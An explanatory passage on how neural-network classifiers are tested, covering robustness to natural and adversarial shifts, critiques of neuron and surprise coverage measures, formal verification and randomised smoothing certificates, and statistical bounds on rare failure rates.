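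Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined the question with 204 ImageNet models. They first had to separate robustness from plain accuracy, since a more accurate model usually does better on any test set. They used ordinary models to find the accuracy on the new images that normally goes with a given accuracy on the old ones. A model's *effective robustness* is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

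$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the old images, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new ones and $\beta$ is the expected accuracy on the new ones. An ImageNet model that gets 80% on the old images should get about 68.6% on the new ones, according to the straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted. If it gets 70% instead, its effective robustness is 1.4 points.

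Taori and colleagues then compared each model's effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set with its effective robustness to artificial changes. The correlation was 0.24 for blur, noise, simulated weather and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for gradient attacks with small budgets. How well a model withstood the attacks was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would do unusually well on the new photographs. One reason may be that even the more accurate models that stood out, most of them trained on far more data, beat the expected accuracy by only one or two points, which left little to predict.

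The result was different for natural changes that resemble an attack. In one test, Taori and colleagues took short stretches of video whose frames look alike to people and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained models beat the expected accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. They lost less accuracy from frame to frame, but they started from a lower level. Among networks of one common design, the adversarially trained ones scored 8.5 points lower than the ordinary ones on the worst frames of the first collection and 0.7 points lower on those of the second.

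Training against attacks can help with large natural changes, although one might expect it to help only with small ones. One test set contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, which differ from photographs far more than neighbouring video frames differ from each other. On this set, one adversarially trained network scored 22.7 points above the expected accuracy and 5.7 points above the same network without that training.

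Taori and colleagues found no single artificial test that consistently predicted performance across the natural tests. All their models date from 2020 or earlier, and the correlations may differ for newer ones. A tester who wanted to use attacks to predict performance on natural tests would have to measure the relationship again for their own models and kind of input, which would require new, labelled natural images.

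## Coverage measures and the evidence against them

Labelling new images is slow, so testers would like a number that shows, without labels, whether they have tested a network enough. Programmers use a similar measure called *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. Suppose the post office's sorting program has a separate branch for postal codes that begin with 0, and no test includes such a postal code. A coverage tool reports that the branch never ran, so the programmer knows the tests couldn't have exposed a mistake in it.

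Researchers disagree about the value of high code coverage. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) treat the link between code coverage and software quality as well established. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) cite a 2014 study that found no strong correlation between coverage and how well tests detect faults. Whichever view is right, coverage is still useful for finding branches that the tests never ran.

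Code coverage is little help in testing a neural network, because the same few lines of arithmetic process every image, and a single image of a digit runs nearly all of them. Researchers therefore looked for something inside the network to count instead. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) review 89 papers on this idea, the earliest from 2017. They write that the approach assumes testers are more likely to find errors when they explore more of a model's behaviour.

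### Counting active neurons

A neuron computes one number, its *activation*, from the outputs of the layer before it. Pei and colleagues introduced *neuron coverage* in 2017 with DeepXplore, one of the test generators whose images people checked for validity. It is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one image in the test set $T$:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\big|\{n\in N : a_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x\in T\}\big|}{|N|}.$$

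Here $N$ is the set of all neurons and $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on image $x$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within its layer. Take an invented network with four neurons and a threshold of 0.5:

| Image added | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
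| Crossed 7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 75% |

The crossed seven doesn't increase coverage, because other images have already activated neurons 1 and 3. It is the first image to activate both together, but neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. Coverage also depends on the threshold. At 0.25, the first three images are enough to reach 100%. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured eight real networks on sets of ordinary images and found average coverage of 86% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75.

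A network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, but a test set may reach full coverage with only one of them. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network with one neuron that detects vehicles and another that detects stop signs. A single photograph of a car at a stop sign covers both neurons, even if the test set has no images of a car alone, a sign alone or an empty road.

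Ma and colleagues proposed finer measures in 2018 under the name DeepGauge. For *k-multisection coverage*, the tester records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron on the training data, divides that range into $k$ equal sections, and calculates the share of all sections that the test images reach. If every neuron in the table ranged from 0 to 1 in training and $k$ is 4, the first three images reach 11 of the 16 sections. The crossed seven reaches a twelfth by putting neuron 3 between 0.5 and 0.75 for the first time. But any other image that put neuron 3 in that section, such as a slightly bolder plain seven, would have had the same effect.

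Another DeepGauge measure, *boundary coverage*, counts activations that fall outside the range seen in training.

### Surprise compared with the training data

Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed two versions of *surprise adequacy*, a measure of how unusual an image's activations are compared with those of the training images.

The likelihood-based version estimates the density of the training images' activations around the new image's activations, then takes the negative natural logarithm of that density. If the density is a thousand times lower for one image than for another, its score is about 7 points higher.

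The distance-based version is a ratio of two distances between activations. Suppose the network labels an image "7". The first distance is from that image to the most similar training image labelled "7". The second is from that training image to the nearest training image of any other class. The surprise is the first distance divided by the second. If the distances are 2 and 8, the surprise is 0.25. An image 6 away from the same training 7 would score 0.75.

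*Surprise coverage* divides the range of surprise values into buckets, often 1,000, and reports the share that contain at least one test image. A set of 100 images can therefore cover at most 10% of 1,000 buckets. Surprise values compare each image with the training data, so the score doesn't depend on which digits appear in the mail. A crossed seven may be surprising because the people who wrote the training digits never crossed theirs, even in a country where everyone else does.

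### Raising coverage by gradient

Activations have gradients just as the loss does, so an attack can try to raise coverage and cause an error at the same time. DeepXplore alters an image to activate more neurons while making several similar networks disagree about it. Harel-Canada and colleagues added a coverage term to two standard attacks, projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's. For the latter, the problem becomes

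$$\text{minimise } \alpha\,A(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_\infty + \lambda\sum_l D\big(h_l(x+\delta),\,U\big).$$

The attack score $A$ is low when the network makes a mistake, and $h_l$ lists the activations in layer $l$. The last term measures how far those activations are from being equal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ (a measure of how much two distributions differ) and the uniform distribution $U$. Making a layer's activations more equal raises the lowest ones, and some of those neurons then cross the threshold.

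At a threshold of 0.2, this increased coverage by an average of 17% relative to the unaltered images. It also lowered the attack's average success rate from 65% with $\lambda = 0$ to 35% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$.

### Why adversarial inputs were a poor test of the measures

The early evidence for coverage measures came largely from adversarial inputs. Researchers added adversarial images to an equal number of natural ones and found that coverage went up. They concluded that coverage was related to a test set's ability to reveal errors.

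When adding adversarial images to a test set raises its coverage, the increase may come from the larger number of images rather than from the errors they cause. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, using a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Its k-multisection coverage was 58.53% on 5,000 test images. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more natural images instead raised it slightly more, to 64.50%.

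Even when test sets are the same size, adversarial images may raise coverage because they are unnatural rather than because the network gets them wrong. They can push neurons to values that no natural image produces, and boundary coverage counts exactly those values. Using the measure to judge how thoroughly adversarial inputs test a network would then be circular. A fair test would use only natural images and check whether test sets with higher coverage produce more errors.

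Chen and colleagues did control for size, making hundreds of equally large test sets with random proportions of natural and adversarial inputs. They did this for nine combinations of model and dataset, including one for speech. The measures that count neurons generally had no more than a weak positive correlation with the share of errors, but likelihood-based surprise coverage had at least a moderate correlation in more than half of the nine cases.

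In these mixed sets, though, a larger share of adversarial inputs means both more errors and more unnatural images, and a measure of surprise may respond only to the unnatural images. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chen's team found no strong correlation between surprise coverage and the error rate when the sets contained only natural inputs.

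### More coverage, but not better tests

Harel-Canada and colleagues used their modified attacks to make 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, which classified digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. For each network, attack and threshold, they checked whether sets with higher neuron coverage were better in three respects. They counted a correlation of at least 0.7 as strong.

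| Property of the test set | How they measured it | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects detected | Attack success rate | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | Two standard scores for generated images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output diversity | How evenly the predictions spread over the labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

A threshold of 0.7 is demanding. For one network, the correlations with attack success were mostly between 0.5 and 0.6, and all of them count as failures here. Some of the negative correlations also probably come from the method, since a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to coverage in the search and less to causing errors. I therefore wouldn't conclude from the 33 negative results that coverage makes tests worse in general. But people who generate tests this way also put less weight on causing errors in order to increase coverage,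 and the results on naturalness and output diversity give them little reason to do so.

The researchers' digit experiment shows how raising coverage can reduce output diversity. They started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and raised the network's coverage by about 40%. Afterwards, 45% of the predictions were "8". Images of eights tend to activate more of that network's neurons than other digits do, so getting the network to classify other digits as 8s is an easy way to increase coverage. The researchers also found that DeepXplore and a related tool had turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer.

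Yan and colleagues tested whether increasing coverage leads to better models, using eight networks and three datasets. In each of ten steps, they added the 250 adversarial images that increased coverage most to the training data and retrained the network. Coverage kept rising, but robustness to attacks went up and down. Across the networks, the correlations between coverage and the measures of robustness were mostly weak, with absolute values never much above 0.4.

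"Model quality" in this study means resistance to attacks, so the study does not directly show whether coverage is related to the failure rate on ordinary inputs. It also measured the coverage of the training data, while a tester wants to judge a test set. In a second experiment, closer to the tester's problem, Yan and colleagues changed a gradient attack so that it had to find errors without altering coverage much, and it still succeeded almost every time. A set of images can therefore contain hundreds of new failures and hardly change the coverage figure. In conventional software, a test can also fail without running any new code, but here an attack could reliably produce such failures.

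### Natural images and distinct faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran a fairer test by using only natural images and comparing test sets of equal size. For six combinations of network and dataset and five sizes from 100 to 1,000 images, they drew 60 random subsets of the test data and checked whether subsets with higher coverage revealed more faults.

Since many misclassified images may fail for the same reason, they grouped similar ones into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. They based the clusters on features from VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and on each image's correct and predicted labels. To test whether images in a cluster shared a cause, they retrained networks on 85% of a cluster's images, for ten large clusters per network. Two retrained networks got an average of 67% and 69% of the cluster's remaining images right, and the first got only 28% right in other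 clusters. So the clusters partly reflect shared causes.

The table shows how many of the 30 comparisons for each measure gave a statistically significant positive correlation with the number of faults.

| Measure | Significant positive correlations |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 of 30 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 of 30 |
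| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 of 30 |
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |

Chance alone would produce about one in 30, so the coverage measures did little better than that. The measure that did well, *geometric diversity*, ignores the network under test. It represents each image as a list of VGG-16 features, treats the lists as arrows, and computes the squared volume of the box that they span:

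$$G(S) = \det\big(V_S V_S^{\mathsf T}\big).$$

Here $V_S$ has one row of features per image. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1, while two with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) have a diversity of 0.01 because their features are nearly the same.

The result for geometric diversity is very consistent, but the correlations may still be weak, since with 60 subsets a correlation of about 0.25 is enough to be significant. The measure may also have an advantage because it uses the same VGG-16 features that define the faults, and diverse images might fall into more clusters of any kind. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this on two networks by clustering all the test images, whether correctly classified or not. Subsets that covered more of these clusters did not reveal more faults, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for the other networks.

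In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the plain error rate and either coverage or diversity. This side result matters more when the goal is to estimate a failure rate. They consider the error rate misleading because it counts the same fault many times. That is reasonable in debug testing, but users also meet the same fault many times. If 40% of crossed sevens fail for a single reason, the post office still has to deal with every misdirected letter.

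### Predicting fault detection for one model

The best case for adequacy measures does not rely on a high score meaning the same thing everywhere. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, fit a separate prediction for each network:

1. Find the network's faults by clustering its mistakes on the labelled training data.
2. Draw many subsets of the training data, from small to large. For each, compute an adequacy score and the share of faults it detects.
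3. Fit a curve that predicts the share of faults from the score.
4. Compute the score of a new, unlabelled test set and read the predicted share off the curve.

They tried both kinds of surprise coverage, a separate measure of how fully the tests cover the features of the input data, and a *mutation score*. To compute the mutation score, they slightly damaged copies of the network, for example by shuffling some weights, and checked whether the test images exposed the damage. The version that worked best counts the classes in which each damaged copy, or *mutant*, misreads an image that the original read correctly. It then divides the total by the number of mutants times the number of classes. For example, say the original correctly reads four test digits, 3, 5, 3 and 7. If one mutant misreads the first two and another misreads all four, they fail on two and three classes. With ten classes,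 the score is 5 out of 20, or 0.25.

Across eight combinations of network and dataset, including ImageNet, predictions from the mutation score closely followed actual fault detection, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). The predicted detection rates were off by about 9 percentage points on average. Distance-based surprise coverage and feature coverage had an $R^2$ of at least 0.90, but their average errors were about 17 and 18 points. Likelihood-based surprise coverage, the most promising measure in Chen's study, predicted fault detection poorly.

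These results seem to contradict the zero out of 30 for distance-based surprise coverage. The main difference is probably that Aghababaeyan's team compared subsets of the same size, while Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used subsets of many sizes. A larger subset fills more buckets and hits more faults, so both numbers rise together. A curve based only on the number of images might predict fault detection fairly well too, and comparing the scores with it would show how much they add.

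In TEASMA, a mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to detecting about 20% of the faults in one network and 80% in another, so a rule such as "test until the score reaches 0.8" would be far too lenient for some models. The researchers didn't try neuron coverage, citing the earlier studies that had found no significant correlation between it and errors or faults.

The method also assumes that the training and test data have similar distributions. If neither contains crossed sevens, the curve can fit perfectly and predict an excellent detection rate for a test set that misses the largest failure region in the mail.

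### Coverage as a way to choose images

Even a poor measure of adequacy might help testers decide which images to label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 selection methods on 13 models for images, text and Android apps. Their 1,640 scenarios included five kinds of change in the inputs, such as corrupted images and a different mix of labels. In one task, each method picked a small set to label, and the researchers checked how closely the model's accuracy on that set matched its accuracy on the whole collection.

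Zhang and colleagues recommend estimating accuracy with methods that favour diverse inputs, which did best, ahead of even the methods designed for this task. These include neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage, but also geometric diversity and another measure based on image features, so their success as a group does not show that counting active neurons is enough.

This is the most favourable recent evidence that diversity can help a sample represent a larger set. Choosing a diverse sample could save a lot of labelling, but only if the tester already has a collection that resembles the mail.

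Guo and colleagues list how structural coverage relates to the goals of testing as one of the field's open problems. They also describe uses that don't depend on coverage predicting a failure rate. A test generator can keep an altered image because it activates something new, then alter it again, much as evolutionary search fills a map of features. Coverage is useful if this process finds failures that other searches miss, even if the final percentage means little.

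### From activation counts to representativeness

Coverage measures record whether something happened at least once, but not how often, which limits what they can show about the operational distribution. Suppose a digit classifier gets 100 of 10,000 test images wrong, and someone adds nine more copies of each of those 100 images. The test error rises from 1% to 9.2%, but neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and surprise coverage stay the same, so they cannot show which set is closer to the operational distribution. The less representative set can even score higher, since replacing most of the plain ones and sevens with rare or damaged digits would raise coverage.

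Activations could still be useful in a comparison with logged inputs. The tester would run the network on the test set and on an equally large random sample of logged mail, then compare how often each neuron, or each combination of neurons, is active. If a combination is active on 2% of the mail but never on the test set, the test set is probably missing some kind of mail. This would be the closest equivalent to discovering that a branch of the sorting program never ran. The comparison needs no labels, but it does need the logs, which supply the information about $P$ that the coverage percentage lacks.

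A close match would be weaker evidence. To rely on it, the tester would need to know from labelled, natural inputs that test sets with matching activations also give accurate failure rates for this kind of model. Even then, the network's mistakes could hide a difference. If crossed sevens produce nearly the same activations as ordinary fours, the network will classify them as fours, and comparing activations won't separate them either. A test set with a few extra fours and no crossed sevens could then match the mail almost perfectly.

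## What a proof of local robustness covers

Coverage measures summarise the inputs that someone has tried. A proof of local robustness can also cover inputs that nobody has tried. For example, it can show that a model gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of one scanned 7. Developers call a model with such proofs "certifiably robust", but the proofs do not show that it will rarely fail in use, as the term can suggest.

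### Checking every image near a seed

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, treat proving local robustness as a search for a solution to a set of equations and inequalities. For a scanned 7 and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the inequalities keep each pixel within 0.1 of its original value. The equations describe how the network computes its scores. A final condition requires some other digit to score at least as high as "7". Any solution is an image within that budget for which the network may not answer "7". If there is no solution, the network answers "7" for every image within the budget.

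Most of the equations are weighted sums, which are easy to handle. The difficulty comes from the *ReLU*, a step in many networks that replaces a neuron's value with zero if it is negative. For example, a tiny network might have one input $x$, two neurons and the output $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. We can prove that its output never exceeds 1 when $x$ is between −1 and 1 by checking two cases. If $x$ is zero or positive, the second neuron gives 0 and the output is $x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first neuron gives 0 and the output is $-x$, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

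A network with 300 such neurons has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Their program, Reluplex, avoids checking most of the cases. It temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU rule, corrects them one neuron at a time, and splits the problem in two only when the same neuron needs repeated correction. Each split also narrows the range of other neurons, and splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine whether each of the others was active.

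Proofs for larger regions still take far longer. For one input to a small network for aircraft, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that the answer was constant within a distance of 0.01, and about four hours for a distance of 0.1. For another input, it proved that the answer was constant within 0.025 and found a different answer within 0.05, so the nearest change lies between those distances.

### A radius from noisy copies

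Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network's neurons by building a new classifier around it. *Randomised smoothing* adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and runs the original classifier $f$ on each. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

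Suppose $f$ labels a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies "7", with $p_A$ above one half. Changing the image by $\delta$ shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$, but $g$ still answers "7" as long as $f$ labels more than half of the shifted copies "7".

Cohen and colleagues work out the worst case. Among all classifiers that label a share $p_A$ of the original cloud "7", the one that loses the most copies after the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Even that classifier still labels this share of the shifted cloud "7":

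$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The share stays above one half while $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

which is the certified radius. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 2.33 and $R$ is about 1.16. A change of length 0.5 leaves at least 91% of the copies with the label "7", a change of length 1 leaves at least 63%, and at 1.16 the guaranteed share reaches one half.

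On a 784-pixel digit, a certified $L_2$ radius of 1.16 covers any change to a single pixel, because such a change has a length of at most 1. Changing every pixel by 0.05 produces a change of length 1.4, which is outside that radius, so the certificate can't support a claim about every image within 0.1 in $L_\infty$.

The theorem holds for any $f$, including networks too large for exact verification, but it applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$. The post office would have to use $g$, which means running $f$ on noisy copies of each image, because $f$ alone may still misclassify inputs very close to that image.

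Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and 100,000 fresh copies to count how often $f$ gives that label. It then replaces $p_A$ with a lower limit at 99.9% confidence, and abstains if that limit is not above one half. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label, using the lower limit reduces the radius from 1.16 to 1.145. If the count used only 100 copies and 99 got the label, the radius would be 0.67. Even if all 100,000 copies get the label, the procedure cannot certify a radius above about 1.9 at this noise level.

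The 99.9% means that, over the random noise drawn for one image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. It does not measure how likely the label is to be right, or how often the reader will fail on the post office's mail.

### Certified accuracy is an average over test images

To summarise many certificates, researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least $r$:

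$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[g(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } R(x_i)\ge r\big].$$

Certified accuracy counts an image only if the classifier's answer is correct and certified to stay constant within the radius, because a constant answer can be wrong. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, and 12% at a radius of 3. Adding more noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. The classifier they used for the smaller radius had an ordinary accuracy of 67%, and the one for the larger radius had 44%.

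Successful attacks give an upper limit on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy gives a lower one. The two limits can be far apart when a verifier runs out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for two CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of up to 2/255. A verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

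| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

If every undecided image were robust, the first network's robust accuracy would be 72.6% and the second's 74.6%. The wider network has lower certified accuracy, but it could be the more robust of the two.

These limits also describe a share of the test images, so faults in the test set affect them too. Cohen and colleagues computed certified accuracy on only 500 ImageNet images. With 500 images and a certified accuracy of 50%, sampling error alone is about 4.4 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. Any bias from an unrepresentative test set is in addition to that sampling error.

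Suppose the carmaker's pedestrian detector is correct and certified on 60% of daytime images and 10% of night-time ones. If 20% of the scenes drivers encounter are at night, its certified accuracy in use is 50%. A test set without night-time images gives an estimate of about 60%, however many images it contains.

Proofs for the regions around the test images also don't guarantee that the reader will work on the mail. If proofs show that the reader is correct throughout a set of regions, its failure rate is at most the probability that a digit falls outside all of them. A new digit falls inside an $L_\infty$ region of radius 0.1 only if some test image matches it to within 0.1 at each of its 784 pixels. Moving the 7 in a test image sideways by two pixels takes it outside that image's region. For handwriting on mail, the upper limit on the failure rate would therefore be close to 100%.

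The post office could instead certify each new digit as it arrives. But new digits come without labels, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that wrong answers can be certified too. If an attacker has altered a 7 so that the reader confidently answers "1", the procedure may certify the "1", and the radius would then be a distance within which the answer stays wrong. Cullen and colleagues add that a radius means little unless we know how far apart the inputs are. A radius of 2 might contain all the other samples in a dataset or none of them.

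### Rules for a whole range of inputs

For some systems, engineers can state the right answer across a large region of inputs without starting from a labelled example. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

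Under one rule, "clear of conflict" must never be the preferred advice when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft above a certain speed. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the rule applied, for every combination of distance, direction, heading and the two speeds within those ranges. Katz and colleagues note that an earlier method of certifying such systems, which tested them in 1.5 million simulated encounters, could not rule out a fault between the tested points.

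The rules need checking as well. Reluplex found violations of another rule in 35 networks. Katz and colleagues later judged these violations acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice. Checking a third rule revealed a real fault that simulations had also shown. Even where every rule holds, someone still has to show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision.

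Verifying these networks has become much faster. In 2017, Reluplex took more than four days of computing to check one rule on 41 networks, and ran out of time on the other four. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, three tools settled all 186 combinations of rule and network with a limit of 116 seconds per combination.

### Why images and text lack such rules

A similar rule for the digit reader would have to describe all images of a 7 with conditions on 784 pixel values, and writing those conditions would be as hard as the recognition task. The same is true of text. A developer may want a chatbot to recognise every way of asking whether it is human, but nobody can list them all.

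Verifiers therefore usually work with regions around known examples. The safeNLP benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' competition does this for sentences. Its designers generate rewordings of a sentence and convert each into 30 numbers, which they treat as a point. They draw the smallest box that contains these points, and the verifier checks whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The best tools settled all 1,080 boxes, proving that every point was labelled correctly in 418 and finding a wrongly labelled point in each of the other 662. But a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, and a rewording that the designers did not generate may fall outside it.

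Another workaround is to put an image generator in front of the network. In one benchmark, a generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws the view from the car behind. The verifier checks whether a second network's estimate of the distance stays close to the distance given to the generator. With only five inputs, the region is easy to state, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw.

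### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers had built in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108.

Network size is no longer a strict limit. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allowed changes to only one pixel. It proved a smaller share, 123 of 200, for two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, where the properties allowed every pixel value to change by at most one level out of 256. That benchmark left out images that were easy to verify and images with errors that an attack could find, so the share proved is not the share of ordinary images that a verifier could handle.

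Verifiers can also be wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic and did not fully guarantee its answers. In the 2026 competition, the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample. They penalised α,β-CROWN once and another tool 94 times. One tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties. The rules count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so that tool's perfect score does not establish that all 200 properties hold. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal.

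Reported certified accuracies have also risen for smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76% to 81% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 3 in $L_1$ (the sum of all the pixel changes), compared with 29% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The new method estimates the effect of noise from a linear approximation of the network around each image. Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs no such approximation, so the percentages may not be comparable if the newer guarantee fails where the real network departs from the linear approximation.

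## How failure rates can be estimated

A proof covers every input in a region, but hardly any digits in the mail fall in the regions around a test set's images. To find out how often the digit reader fails in use, a tester has to sample. The simplest way is to draw digits at random from the mail, label them and count the reader's errors.

For a good model the count may be zero, and then the usual formula for the margin of error is no help, because it gives 0% ± 0%. If the failure rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

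$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model passes all $n$ tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most $3/n$, because a model with a higher rate would pass all $n$ less than one time in twenty. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound is 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure.

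Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite a study in which one unwanted behaviour never occurred in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. They point out that this does not mean the rate is zero; the upper bound is about 0.11%. In their own example, they asked the language model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret tokens. Using a plain equality test is a mistake because its running time can leak information about the secret. In a typical set of 2,000 attempts, the model never made this mistake, either before or after training meant to prevent it, so 2,000 attempts were too few to tell whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand to show that it had.

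Estimating a small rate takes even more tests than bounding it. With $k$ failures, the margin of error is roughly $2/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires about 100 failures. If the model fails once in 100,000 uses, finding that many failures takes about ten million labelled tests.

### Drawing more of the likely failures

A tester can reduce the work by drawing more of the inputs that are likely to fail, as long as they know how much more. Let $V$ be the distribution they draw from. Then

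$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim V}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{V(x)}\,\mathbf 1[f(x)\neq c(x)]\right].$$

Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. The fraction is the weight of each failure. If the tester was ten times as likely to draw a failing input as the post office is to receive it, that failure counts for one tenth. The method requires only that the *support* of $V$ (the inputs it can produce) include every failing input that can come up under $P$.

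In the earlier example, crossed sevens make up 2% of the mail, and the digit reader gets 40% of them wrong and 0.5% of everything else, so its overall failure rate is 1.29%. Suppose a simple program can pick out crossbars in unlabelled scans, and the tester has a budget of 1,000 labels.

| Crossed sevens in the sample | Weight of each | Weight of other digits | Average estimate | Margin of error |
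|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, as in the mail | 1 | 1 | 1.29% | ±0.71 points |
| 20% | 0.1 | 1.225 | 1.29% | ±0.52 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 1.96 | 1.29% | ±0.62 |
| 90% | 0.022 | 9.8 | 1.29% | ±1.39 |
| 100% | 0.02 | none drawn | 0.80% | ±0.06 |

Moderately oversampling crossed sevens narrows the margin of error. When they make up 90% of the sample, the margin is wider than for a plain random sample, because only about 100 other digits are left and a single failure among them adds almost a percentage point to the estimate. If the sample contains only crossed sevens, the support condition fails and the estimate leaves out every failure on other digits, even though its margin of error is by far the smallest in the table.

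### A thousand cells out of a million

Suppose a tester divides the possible inputs into a million cells that are equally likely to come up in use. Suppose also that the model gets either every input in a cell right or every input wrong. The tester searches 1,000 of the cells and finds 100 where the model fails.

The raw yield is 10%. But each failing cell has a probability of only one in a million, so the 100 together account for one input in 10,000, which is a lower bound on the failure rate. The upper bound is 99.91%, since only 900 cells are known to be good and the 999,000 untested cells could all fail.

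If the tester had instead picked the 1,000 cells at random, the same 100 failures would have given an estimated failure rate of 10% ± 1.9 points. But the search targeted cells that seemed likely to fail, so its failure rate can't be used to estimate the rate among the skipped cells. If the tester checks a random sample of 3,000 skipped cells and none fails, then at 95% confidence the failure rate among all skipped cells is at most 0.1%, and the overall rate is between 0.01% and 0.11%.

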